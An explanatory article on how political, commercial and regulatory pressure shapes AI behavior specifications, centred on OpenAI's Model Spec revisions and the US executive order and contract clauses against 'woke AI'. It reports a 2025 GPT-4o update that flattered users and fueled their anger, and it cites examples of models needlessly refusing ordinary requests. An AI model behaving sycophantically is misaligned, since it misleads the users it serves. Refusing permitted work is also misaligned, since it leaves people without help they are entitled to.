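# Political, commercial and regulatory pressure on AI behavior specifications

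## How AI behavior is specified and where pressure can enter

A behavior specification is an AI developer's written statement of how its models should behave, such as which requests they should refuse, how they should treat political questions, and whose instructions they should follow when two people's instructions conflict. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published one called the Model Spec since May 2024. Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. Microsoft issued its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The term also covers system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, which users do not normally see.

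Developers often revise their AI behavior specifications, and outsiders care about the result because a single model may answer questions for hundreds of millions of users. Governments, owners, customers, regulators and litigants have all sought changes. In 2025, for example, a US executive order made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Disputes over such changes are usually about whether pressure caused an amendment (any change to the text, announced or not) and whether that makes the amendment illegitimate. Both questions depend on how the text reaches a model and who helps write it.

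### The layers of control

The model itself is the slowest thing to change. Its learned behavior is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To train a model toward a specification, a developer typically collects example conversations, grades the model's answers against the written rules, and adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. A retrained version can still reach the public within weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-5.3 Instant, an everyday ChatGPT model, on March 3 and March 16, 2026. Outsiders can't work out how a model will behave by reading its weights, so they have to rely on the company's short notice and their own tests.

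Developers can change a system prompt in minutes because they don't have to retrain the model. In January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Its notice described the intended effect but did not include the new wording.

An episode from April 2025 shows the two speeds. On April 25 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts and fueled their anger. According to a company statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began a full return to the older model. The prompt was evidently not the whole cause, since OpenAI still needed to replace the model. The public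 learned how the prompt had changed only because a hacker had extracted both versions from the model. Willison found that the old version had instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences.

Other programs around the model filter, monitor or redirect conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. That autumn the company was also using a router to send conversations showing acute distress to a different model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but users generally have little way of knowing which component produced a refusal.

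The usage policy sets binding rules for what customers may do with the model, whereas the behavior specification describes how the model itself should behave. A developer can forbid customers from a use that the model will still assist with. Anyone can read the published policy, though a large customer may negotiate private terms.

These differences matter both to people pressing for a change and to people trying to detect one. A prompt edit is quick, easy to reverse and hard to see, while an amendment to a published specification takes longer to affect the model but leaves a record. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI warned that it would not write a blog post for every later update. It promised instead to keep the versions on a public website and in a code repository, where outsiders can compare them line by line.

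### Who can override what

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The table shows the ranking in the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains | Nothing in a conversation, including OpenAI's own system messages |
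| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, detailed policies or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI's system messages can also override system-level rules in the Spec |
| Developer | Businesses that build on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions; developers can explicitly override the defaults |
| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher-level instructions; users and developers can explicitly override the defaults |
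| Guideline | The Spec | Any of the above, including a hint from context |

An amendment's reach depends on its level. A new root rule binds every customer in every conversation, while a user can override a new guideline simply by asking for something else. A rule can therefore lose force without any change to its wording, and a reader who looks only for altered sentences could miss it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, except that one principle, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, had dropped from root to user level.

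Only OpenAI can write at the system level, and it acknowledges that the businesses using its models may not know that a system message exists, let alone what is in it. The company has made public commitments about how it will use such messages in ChatGPT, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it keeps them.

### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company revises the document. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on it or propose an amendment, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs give input, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that reviewers often reach real consensus once they have written the trade-offs down precisely, but it does not say who decides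 when they don't.

So the people responsible for legal risk, press coverage and government relations are already part of the process of specifying AI behavior. Their involvement is reasonable, and a company would be negligent to keep its lawyers away from such a document. But it means political and legal considerations can enter the text through the normal process.

OpenAI names four recurring sources of updates:

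- public feedback, including confusion over the wording and failures in the models' behavior
- problems that staff notice during development and testing
- changes in behavior and safety policy, when "higher-level constraints or commitments" change and the Spec has to follow
- new capabilities and products, such as autonomous agents or services for users under 18

The list does not include a government's demand or an executive's order, but either could arrive under the third heading. If senior management settles a matter with a regulator and hands down the result as a new constraint, the drafters' task is to express it clearly, and the published record may show a policy update without its origin. The release notes also describe what changed in some detail but seldom identify who asked for it.

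The Model Spec also includes a goal that makes outside threats to OpenAI a recognized consideration. Alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm, the October 2025 text lists maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate", which OpenAI explains as protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The goal appears in a preamble rather than as a direct instruction to the model, but OpenAI says the preamble should help settle ambiguities in applying the rest of the document. The phrase can be read innocently, since OpenAI can't help anyone if courts shut it down, or as permission to give in to anyone who can do the company enough damage. The wording supports both readings, and which one is applied matters a good deal in a hard case.

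The process can also take in outside views that carry no threat. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had gathered opinions on model behavior from more than 1,000 people around the world and turned their disagreements with the Spec into proposals for internal review. It adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The participants could not punish OpenAI for refusing, so the exercise is a useful baseline for judging cases where outsiders could.

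### The gap between text and behavior

OpenAI has repeatedly conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, most recently in October 2026, when it reorganized the document around five values. OpenAI gives several causes. Training may lag behind the text, which usually describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally instill the wrong behavior, and it cannot cover every situation that users create. And a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change.

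The sycophantic GPT-4o violated OpenAI's Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the spec already had an entire section against sycophancy.

When OpenAI finds that training has produced behavior at odds with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the text. Some amendments therefore describe what a model already does, so a new sentence in the Spec does not always mark the start of a new policy.

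Measuring how well models comply with a specification is useful, but only to a point. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios, released by OpenAI in March 2026, that covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI interprets the results as a broad improvement across successive models, but acknowledges that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. This matters for studying pressure because, when the rules have changed, a higher compliance score cannot show whether behavior changed with them. Showing that requires asking the model the same questions before and after the amendment. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the procedures developers follow,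 and finds significant gaps in both.

### What counts as outside pressure

Outside pressure should include direct orders from a company's owner, because such orders can skip every review that would otherwise test a change. For example, Elon Musk controls xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, so his demands about Grok's system prompt would ordinarily count as internal.

The developer's ordinary process for revising its specification is a better boundary. Outside pressure is a threat, reward or demand that comes from outside that process. A chief executive who comments on a draft alongside everyone else is taking part in the process, but he is acting outside it if he orders a sentence removed by the next morning. A company lawyer who warns that a passage invites lawsuits is also doing ordinary work, but a plaintiff's threat is still outside pressure when the lawyer reports it in a meeting.

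A developer with no settled process, or one whose process is whatever its owner decides, could claim that nothing ever bypasses its procedures. It is sensible to hold such a developer to any procedure it has publicly described or followed in the past. If there is none, the absence of review is a reason to trust its amendments less.

Outsiders can give a developer reasons and information as well as pressure, which takes the form of threats or rewards. A *reason* is a consideration that bears on whether the specification is any good, and it has the same weight whoever offers it. *Information* is a fact the developer may have lacked, for instance that a model is harming teenagers or that customers want something it refuses to do. A *threat* or *reward* is a consequence that the outsider will bring about or withhold depending on the developer's answer. It changes what is advantageous for the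 company but not the merits of the specification. A rough test is to imagine that the outsider has lost all power over the company. The reason and the information would still matter, but the threat or reward would not.

A single letter can contain facts, an argument and a threat. Suppose a state attorney general writes to a developer that its chatbot encouraged a fifteen-year-old to hide an eating disorder, that children are poorly placed to judge such advice, and that the state will sue unless the model changes within thirty days. If the developer then amends its specification, the letter does not show that the threat caused the change. The developer may have acted on the facts, the argument or the threat, and quite possibly its own staff could not say how much each contributed.

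Feedback is even harder to separate from pressure in commercial cases. When customers cancel their subscriptions, the company both learns what they dislike and loses money. The "license to operate" goal has a similar effect inside the company, because it lets a reviewer cite the likelihood of punishment as a legitimate reason for a change.

### From demand to reaction

A complete case of pressure starts with a demand, followed by a change to the specification, a change in the model's behavior, and a reaction from the public or from whoever made the demand. Each step needs its own evidence. Letters, orders and public statements can establish the demand, and comparing versions can establish the change to the specification, but neither proves that the demand caused the change. A company that revises its specification every few months will often publish a revision shortly after a complaint, even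 if the two are unrelated. The causal claim is weaker if there is evidence that the change was already under way, and stronger if the company abruptly departed from its usual procedure.

Steps can also be missing. In anticipatory compliance, a developer changes its specification to suit a powerful party before that party has formally asked, so there is no demand to find. Some people suspect this happened with OpenAI's February 2025 revision on controversial topics. An amendment may also satisfy the person who demanded it but barely change the model's behavior. Or the developer may change the behavior by editing a prompt or adjusting a filter, without changing the published specification. Users or officials who dislike the new behavior can then make their own demands, which starts the sequence again.

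## OpenAI's 2025 revision on controversial topics

On February 12, 2025, twenty-three days after Donald Trump became US president again, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec that changed how its models should handle political and moral questions. Some observers suspected that the company was trying to please the new administration, whose allies had accused ChatGPT of left-wing bias, but OpenAI denied this. No formal demand for the change has come to light, so if OpenAI did respond to pressure, it would have done so by anticipating what the administration wanted, which is much harder to prove than obedience to an order.

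### How the guidance changed

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, already covered opinion and persuasion. Its default behaviors, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included assuming an objective point of view, encouraging fairness and kindness, expressing uncertainty, and not trying to change anyone's mind.

In the February 2025 version, OpenAI put its guidance on opinion under the heading "Seek the truth together". It kept the objective point of view and explained how to apply it. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should favor the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. When a topic has several significant views, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and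 divide its attention according to how widely accepted and well supported each view is. These two standards can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it, and OpenAI did not rank them.

In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer begins by saying that higher taxes could fund healthcare, education and infrastructure, and mentions the argument that richer people can afford to contribute more. It then gives the opponents' case that higher taxes could discourage investment and drive wealth abroad. It ends by describing the choice as a balance between revenue, economic effects and ideas of fairness, and never takes a side.

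OpenAI did not want the model to treat every question this way. It wanted the model to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and that tall people should be allowed to play sports. In another example, a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI approved "yes" and marked both "no" and a long discussion of the question's complexity as violations.

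The objective point of view is also only a user-level default. In one example, a business overrides it by instructing the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. A neutral answer would violate the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the business's instruction.

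Two other rules had no counterpart among the 2024 headings. Under the first, the model should generally present a perspective from any point on the opinion spectrum when asked. If asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, it should describe achievements such as industrialization while noting that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, it should argue for taxes. OpenAI marked it as a violation to reply that the user is entitled to an opinion and the model isn't there to convince anyone. The rule is compatible with the 2024 default against changing people's minds if that default covered only unrequested persuasion, but otherwise appears to reverse it.

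The second new rule is that no topic is off limits. OpenAI reasoned that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is "itself a form of agenda" because it favors the status quo. In the example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre rather than refuse or discuss only the square's history as a landmark. This rule is a guideline, the weakest level of authority.

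Safety limits still applied. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz listed rules against directing hateful content at protected groups, contributing to violent extremism, and manipulating political views in a targeted way, along with a rule to uphold fairness. A user could therefore ask for a one-sided essay on immigration but not for a campaign to manipulate a chosen group of voters.

### Reasons to suspect anticipatory compliance

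A change counts as anticipatory compliance only if the developer expected a powerful party to reward it or punish its absence, and acted partly for that reason. The case that OpenAI did so begins with complaints from close Trump allies. According to The American Bazaar, several of them, including Elon Musk and the technology investor David Sacks, had accused AI assistants of censoring conservative viewpoints. Sacks had singled out ChatGPT as "programmed to be woke". Musk was also trying to buy OpenAI as part of a consortium. By February Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI, and OpenAI depended on federal goodwill, so it had good reason to care about his opinion.

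OpenAI had also been careful about its political language in the weeks before the revision. After Meta relaxed its content moderation in early January 2025, the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whether his company would follow. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy; CES Shows Not Everything Needs AI* that Lehane pointed her to a section of a forthcoming policy proposal about letting users personalize their AI tools. The proposal also called for AI models to be "politically unbiased by default".

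OpenAI (2025) released its Economic Blueprint, a set of recommendations to the US government, on January 13. The next day, TechCrunch noticed that a new draft had dropped a reference to "politically unbiased" AI, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was streamlining the document and that other texts, including the Model Spec, already made the point about objectivity.

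This edit is weaker evidence than it first appears. The blueprint was a lobbying paper, not a behavior specification, so deleting the phrase did not change the models' instructions. The deletion is also a puzzling response to conservative complaints that ChatGPT was biased, since a company anxious to placate conservatives would more likely have kept a promise of neutrality. OpenAI may have worried that critics could hold the promise of being "politically unbiased" against it, or that the phrase would draw attention to an awkward subject. It may simply have been shortening the paper, as it said. Its explanation about the Model Spec, at least, holds up, because the May 2024 version contained an objectivity default and the version published a month after the edit expanded it.

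The rest of the blueprint is better evidence that OpenAI was courting the administration. In *Star-Spangled AI*, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as partly an attempt to woo the incoming administration with conservative-friendly language, though the group considered its proposals mostly sensible. If that reading is right, OpenAI adjusted the blueprint to its new political audience in January, which makes it more plausible that it did the same with the Model Spec in February. But a global affairs team routinely writes lobbying papers for politicians, and the Model Spec has many contributors from outside that team.

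In the same week as the revision, OpenAI removed warnings that told ChatGPT users when they had violated its policies. Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that the company called this a cosmetic change that did not affect the model's outputs. The article cites Miles Brundage, a former policy leader at OpenAI, who thought it would be unsurprising if the company was also trying to impress the Trump administration. Brundage was guessing, and he wrote on the day of the release that he hadn't read the full document.

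### Other explanations

OpenAI attributed the revision to outside feedback and its own research on model behavior. Its announcement said that the update "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reports that a spokesperson denied any political motive and said the changes reflected a long-held belief in open discussion. The denial is weak evidence, since OpenAI would have said much the same whether or not it was true. Staff expected an argument over the new text, and one told The Verge, "We knew that it would be spicy", in an interview that TechYes reposted.

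OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behavior and commented on proposed rules. It said that early findings had directly informed some of the modifications. These studies came before the larger public-input exercise that OpenAI reported in August 2025. They offer an alternative explanation for some of the changes, but OpenAI did not identify which ones. The pilots could have led to the rule that no topic is off limits, or they could have affected only the model's tone. OpenAI also admitted that the participants did not yet represent broad public opinion.

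A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted its models to refuse less. Many of the violations listed in the February document are needless refusals, such as refusing to defend a limit on building heights, criticize OpenAI for keeping its models closed, or discuss Tiananmen Square. Users find such refusals irritating whatever their politics. In the document, OpenAI also expresses a general dislike of paternalism and predicts that businesses that impose overly restrictive rules on their users will struggle to compete.

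OpenAI was considering loosening its restrictions well before the election. The February document quotes the May 2024 Spec as saying that the company was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexually explicit material in age-appropriate contexts. Trump's allies were not campaigning for this, so OpenAI's interest in it suggests that the company was already moving toward fewer restrictions for reasons unrelated to them. Its later approach to politics could be part of the same shift.

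The new Spec ran to 187 pages, and OpenAI had tested its proposed rules on about 1,000 people, so the company is unlikely to have begun the work after the inauguration on January 20. It could have started after the election on November 5, fourteen weeks before the release, or added a few examples to an older draft in the final days.

### What the timing can establish

The suspicion of political motives covers three separate decisions by OpenAI: what the rules would be, when to publish them, and how to describe them to the public. A company could write a rule for ordinary reasons, hold it until a convenient date, and announce it in language chosen to appeal to a new government. Only the choice of rules affects what the model should do. The objectivity default already existed in 2024, so the new administration's arrival cannot explain it, though the arrival might explain why OpenAI published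 the revision in February or presented the change in terms of intellectual freedom.

Probability gives a rough idea of how much weight the date can bear. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

odds after seeing the date = odds before × (chance of that date if OpenAI was courting the administration ÷ chance of that date if it was not)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that OpenAI was courting the administration. Suppose too that an ordinary revision was equally likely to appear in any month of a particular year, while a company courting the administration had a one in three chance of publishing in the administration's first month. The revision's date is then four times as likely if OpenAI was courting the administration (1/3 ÷ 1/12), and the odds rise to even.

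But observers chose that one-month window after they knew the date. They would probably have been just as suspicious of a revision in December, during the transition, or in April. If any month from November to April would have aroused suspicion, an ordinary revision had a one in two chance of falling within that six-month period. Even if a politically motivated revision was certain to fall within it, the date would only double the odds, to 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the date should raise suspicion somewhat, and less so once the observer counts the other dates that would have looked equally damning.

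Other evidence could separate the explanations much better.

| Evidence | If OpenAI was courting the administration | If this was an ordinary revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The political rules appear after the election, perhaps late and suddenly | Similar rules appear in drafts from before the election |
| Reviewers' comments | Staff cite the administration or its allies as a reason | Staff cite refusals, user complaints or failed tests |
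| Results of the pilot studies | Participants did not ask for the changes | The changes answer participants' objections |
| Scope of the loosening | It is concentrated on conservative grievances | It extends to many unrelated subjects |
| A later change of government | OpenAI alters the rules again to suit the new one | The rules stay broadly the same |

The first three kinds of evidence are inside OpenAI, but the public can already judge the scope of the loosening from the examples in the document. Two of them closely match conservative complaints. One is the question about misgendering and nuclear war. In the other, a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI faults an answer that dwells on marginalized communities and activism. The new rules also require the model to defend taxes, make a case for Stalin, criticize OpenAI and talk about erotica without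 moralizing, none of which was a Republican priority. OpenAI kept its rules on fairness and on hateful content directed at protected groups, which a company intent only on pleasing the administration might have cut. The range of subjects fits a general effort to reduce refusals better than it fits a concession to one party.

Even the two matching examples could have an innocent origin, because a complaint from a powerful person can still be correct. TechCrunch's article reported that AI chatbots all lean left, and that Musk found xAI's Grok more politically correct than he liked, probably because developers train these models on the open internet. If ChatGPT did lecture people about Independence Day, OpenAI had a good reason to fix it. The accusation of anticipatory compliance depends on whether the company would have made the same change without the complaints.

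Judging by the public evidence, the political climate plausibly influenced when and how OpenAI presented the revision, but the evidence that politics determined the rules is weak. OpenAI could strengthen its own account by publishing dated drafts and identifying which changes came from the pilot studies.

It is also unclear how much the revision changed the models. OpenAI reported that, on difficult prompts covering all of the Spec's principles, its newer models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024. That overall result cannot show whether ChatGPT began to answer questions about taxes or affirmative action differently in February 2025. OpenAI did not publish its own test of political bias until later.

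### The guidance in later versions

In July 2025 OpenAI published *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), which again described objectivity as ChatGPT's default and emphasized helping people make up their own minds. The post appeared eight days before Trump signed the executive order against "woke AI", and OpenAI filed it under global affairs, whereas it had filed the announcement of its February revision under safety. The post largely restated the February position, although a suspicious reader could see it as another gesture toward the government.

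By the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI had replaced the platform level of authority with separate root and system levels. The user and guideline levels, where OpenAI had placed its February rules on political questions, worked much as before. In March 2026, OpenAI still counted intellectual freedom among its values.

The political guidance most likely disappeared in the reorganization of October 29, 2026. OpenAI adjusted some default behaviors and retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz objected that the retired "style" guidance included whole sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, which he did not consider matters of style.

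The new Spec keeps objectivity as the default. Constantin reported that the model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz judged the new Spec to be philosophically and practically similar to the previous one.

The 2026 rule permitting the model to take a side differs somewhat in emphasis from the February 2025 document. In an example from the earlier document, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. OpenAI also wanted the model to remind such users that its answer did not necessarily reflect the company's views. Users could already explicitly override the default of objectivity, so the 2026 rule may not permit much that was previously forbidden. But it describes taking a side as something the model can simply do on request, whereas in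 the 2025 example the model treats the request as a joke.

The default was still in place after more than twenty months, which suggests it was not just a brief gesture for the inauguration. But this doesn't settle why OpenAI revised the text in the first place, because the political incentive lasted just as long. Trump was still president in October 2026, and his executive order had given OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the default, so the company would have kept it whether it believed in the policy or was only being careful.

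## US government purchasing rules against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, one for truthfulness and one for political neutrality. The government had made no formal demand when OpenAI revised its Model Spec five months earlier, in February 2025.

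Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order therefore binds developers only through the contracts that agencies write. The government took fourteen months and three versions of one clause to settle what those contracts should require.

### What the order demands

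Trump's main complaint was about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for efforts to represent and treat different social groups fairly. The order calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI". Under the order, DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different groups appear in a model's output, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

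Trump gave three examples without naming the developers. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for people of other races. A third had told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Two of these examples involve images, but the order's binding rules cover only large language models (LLMs), which it defines as models that respond in natural language. The third closely resembles the misgendering example in OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, so OpenAI had addressed this problem in its written guidelines before the government formally raised it.

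The order calls its two standards the Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must stay neutral between parties and must not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

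The exception at the end allows a model to give a one-sided answer when the user requests one, as when an agency speechwriter asks for the best arguments against a carbon tax. It also arguably allows a developer to keep a contestable judgment in its model if the developer is open about it. Trump directed the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy this part of the order by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

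Publishing a behavior specification is therefore one possible way to comply, and a developer might satisfy the government without changing the specification. But the exception applies only to the ban on encoding judgments. The preceding sentence of the order, which forbids manipulating responses in favor of dogmas, has no exception. A developer that openly instructed its model to promote diversity would meet the transparency requirement but might still fail the neutrality standard. The order does not settle which sentence would prevail.

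Each new contract must require the model to comply with the principles. If the vendor fails to fix a violation within a reasonable period and the agency ends the contract, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

### The budget office's instructions to agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order, and took three weeks longer. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had to put the principles into any new solicitation for an LLM and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. By March 11, 2026, they had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violated the principles.

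The memorandum exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The memorandum will expire after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to follow its principles after the memorandum lapsed.

Vought set two levels of disclosure. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for:

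- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes the model's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about:

- system prompts, especially instructions for cases where information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation"
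- the kinds of output that filters block
- training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government
- the vendor's tests for political bias, including their methods and results
- changes that a reseller has made to another company's model

The minimum list doesn't include a behavior specification, so an agency could buy a model knowing what its staff may do with it but not how the developer has told it to behave. System prompts are only on the longer list. The order mentions specifications by name, but neither list does.

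The item about other governments is unusual because it lets a US agency ask a developer for details of changes it made to its model to satisfy foreign regulators, such as those in Europe. Read literally, the wording also covers changes made for California or any other US state.

Vought did not define neutrality or set a passing score. He let agencies adapt the requirements to the product, noting that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. But he told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports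 that contractors could face claims under the Act because of later contract language.

### Three versions of the contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, had to turn the principles into contract language. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told NOTUS that other agencies would probably use the GSA's clause as a template.

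GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026. It published a second for comment on June 17, in a Federal Register notice (GSA, 2026), and issued the current version at the end of September, effective October 19. All three mainly cover the protection of government data, and only a small part of each deals with bias. The table compares the bias rules in the three versions. It draws on GSA's March text, a comparison of the two drafts by lawyers, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and a reporter's account of the current version, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

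| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In effect since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for factual accuracy |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion"; no intentional encoding of partisan judgments | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas"; no embedding of partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other methods | No list of principles and no ban on embedding partisan judgments |
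| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that GSA need not disclose | The same, but GSA must disclose its benchmarks if it penalizes a contractor for bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

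Trump's order explicitly mentioned DEI, Vought left the reference out when restating the principles, and GSA restored it in March and removed it in June. Without that reference, the clause applies equally to a model that promotes diversity programs and one that disparages them. But the officials who enforce the clause still work under an order whose only examples are complaints about DEI, so they may still enforce it unevenly.

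The March draft was stricter than the order in one respect. GSA copied the ban on encoding partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. At least as the clause was worded, a developer could no longer defend a contestable rule in its specification by disclosing it.

GSA also wrote in March that an AI system must not refuse a government request because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". This rule would have overridden many refusals in a behavior specification, including ones unrelated to politics. The rule accompanied a license for "any lawful Government purpose", a phrase close to the demand at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA removed both provisions in June.

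The June draft was otherwise friendlier to contractors. GSA narrowed its claims on their intellectual property and relaxed a ban on foreign AI components. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA also promised written notice and a chance to correct problems before ending a contract for cause. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA became stricter only on bias. It removed the word "commercial", so a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by citing its AI supplier's ordinary business practices.

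### What contractors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Software companies objected most strongly to being held to a standard that nobody had defined. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the planned implementation of the principles infeasible. It argued that language models are probabilistic, so no vendor can guarantee factual accuracy, and that engineers cannot turn "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into technical measures that work every time. It also argued that the draft contradicted itself, because contractors had to detect and reduce bias but the neutrality principle seemed to forbid them from filtering outputs to do so.

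The alliance asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" and to use established public tests, with advance notice, instead of secret ones. A contractor that does not know what GSA will test cannot design a product to pass. But a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them well without changing how it handles others. GSA could avoid both problems by publishing its scoring rules and sample questions while keeping the actual questions private.

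The alliance also opposed disclosing changes made for foreign governments. A global company may add a feature, such as human oversight, because European law requires it and American customers and the company's own engineers want it. The alliance considered it impractical to report every such decision as a concession to a foreign regulator. Outsiders also struggle to trace an amendment to a single cause, but here the companies say they would find it difficult themselves.

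Other contractors complained about liability for models they do not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) points out that many contractors only integrate another company's model into their products. Neutrality depends mostly on the model's training data, weights and base configuration, so an integrator could follow every rule about its own system prompts and still have to pay because the underlying model was biased. Palantir, a data analytics contractor, made a similar argument and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

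Civil liberties groups were more worried about political control. In a joint comment, the privacy organization EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn warned that undefined principles and government-designed tests would give officials wide discretion over which models passed, and could pressure developers to modify their models to suit a particular administration. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, went further, telling NOTUS that the ambiguity was deliberate and meant to dictate how the companies operate. The vagueness could equally have come from officials trying to write a political slogan into a contract, and the later revisions fit that explanation better.

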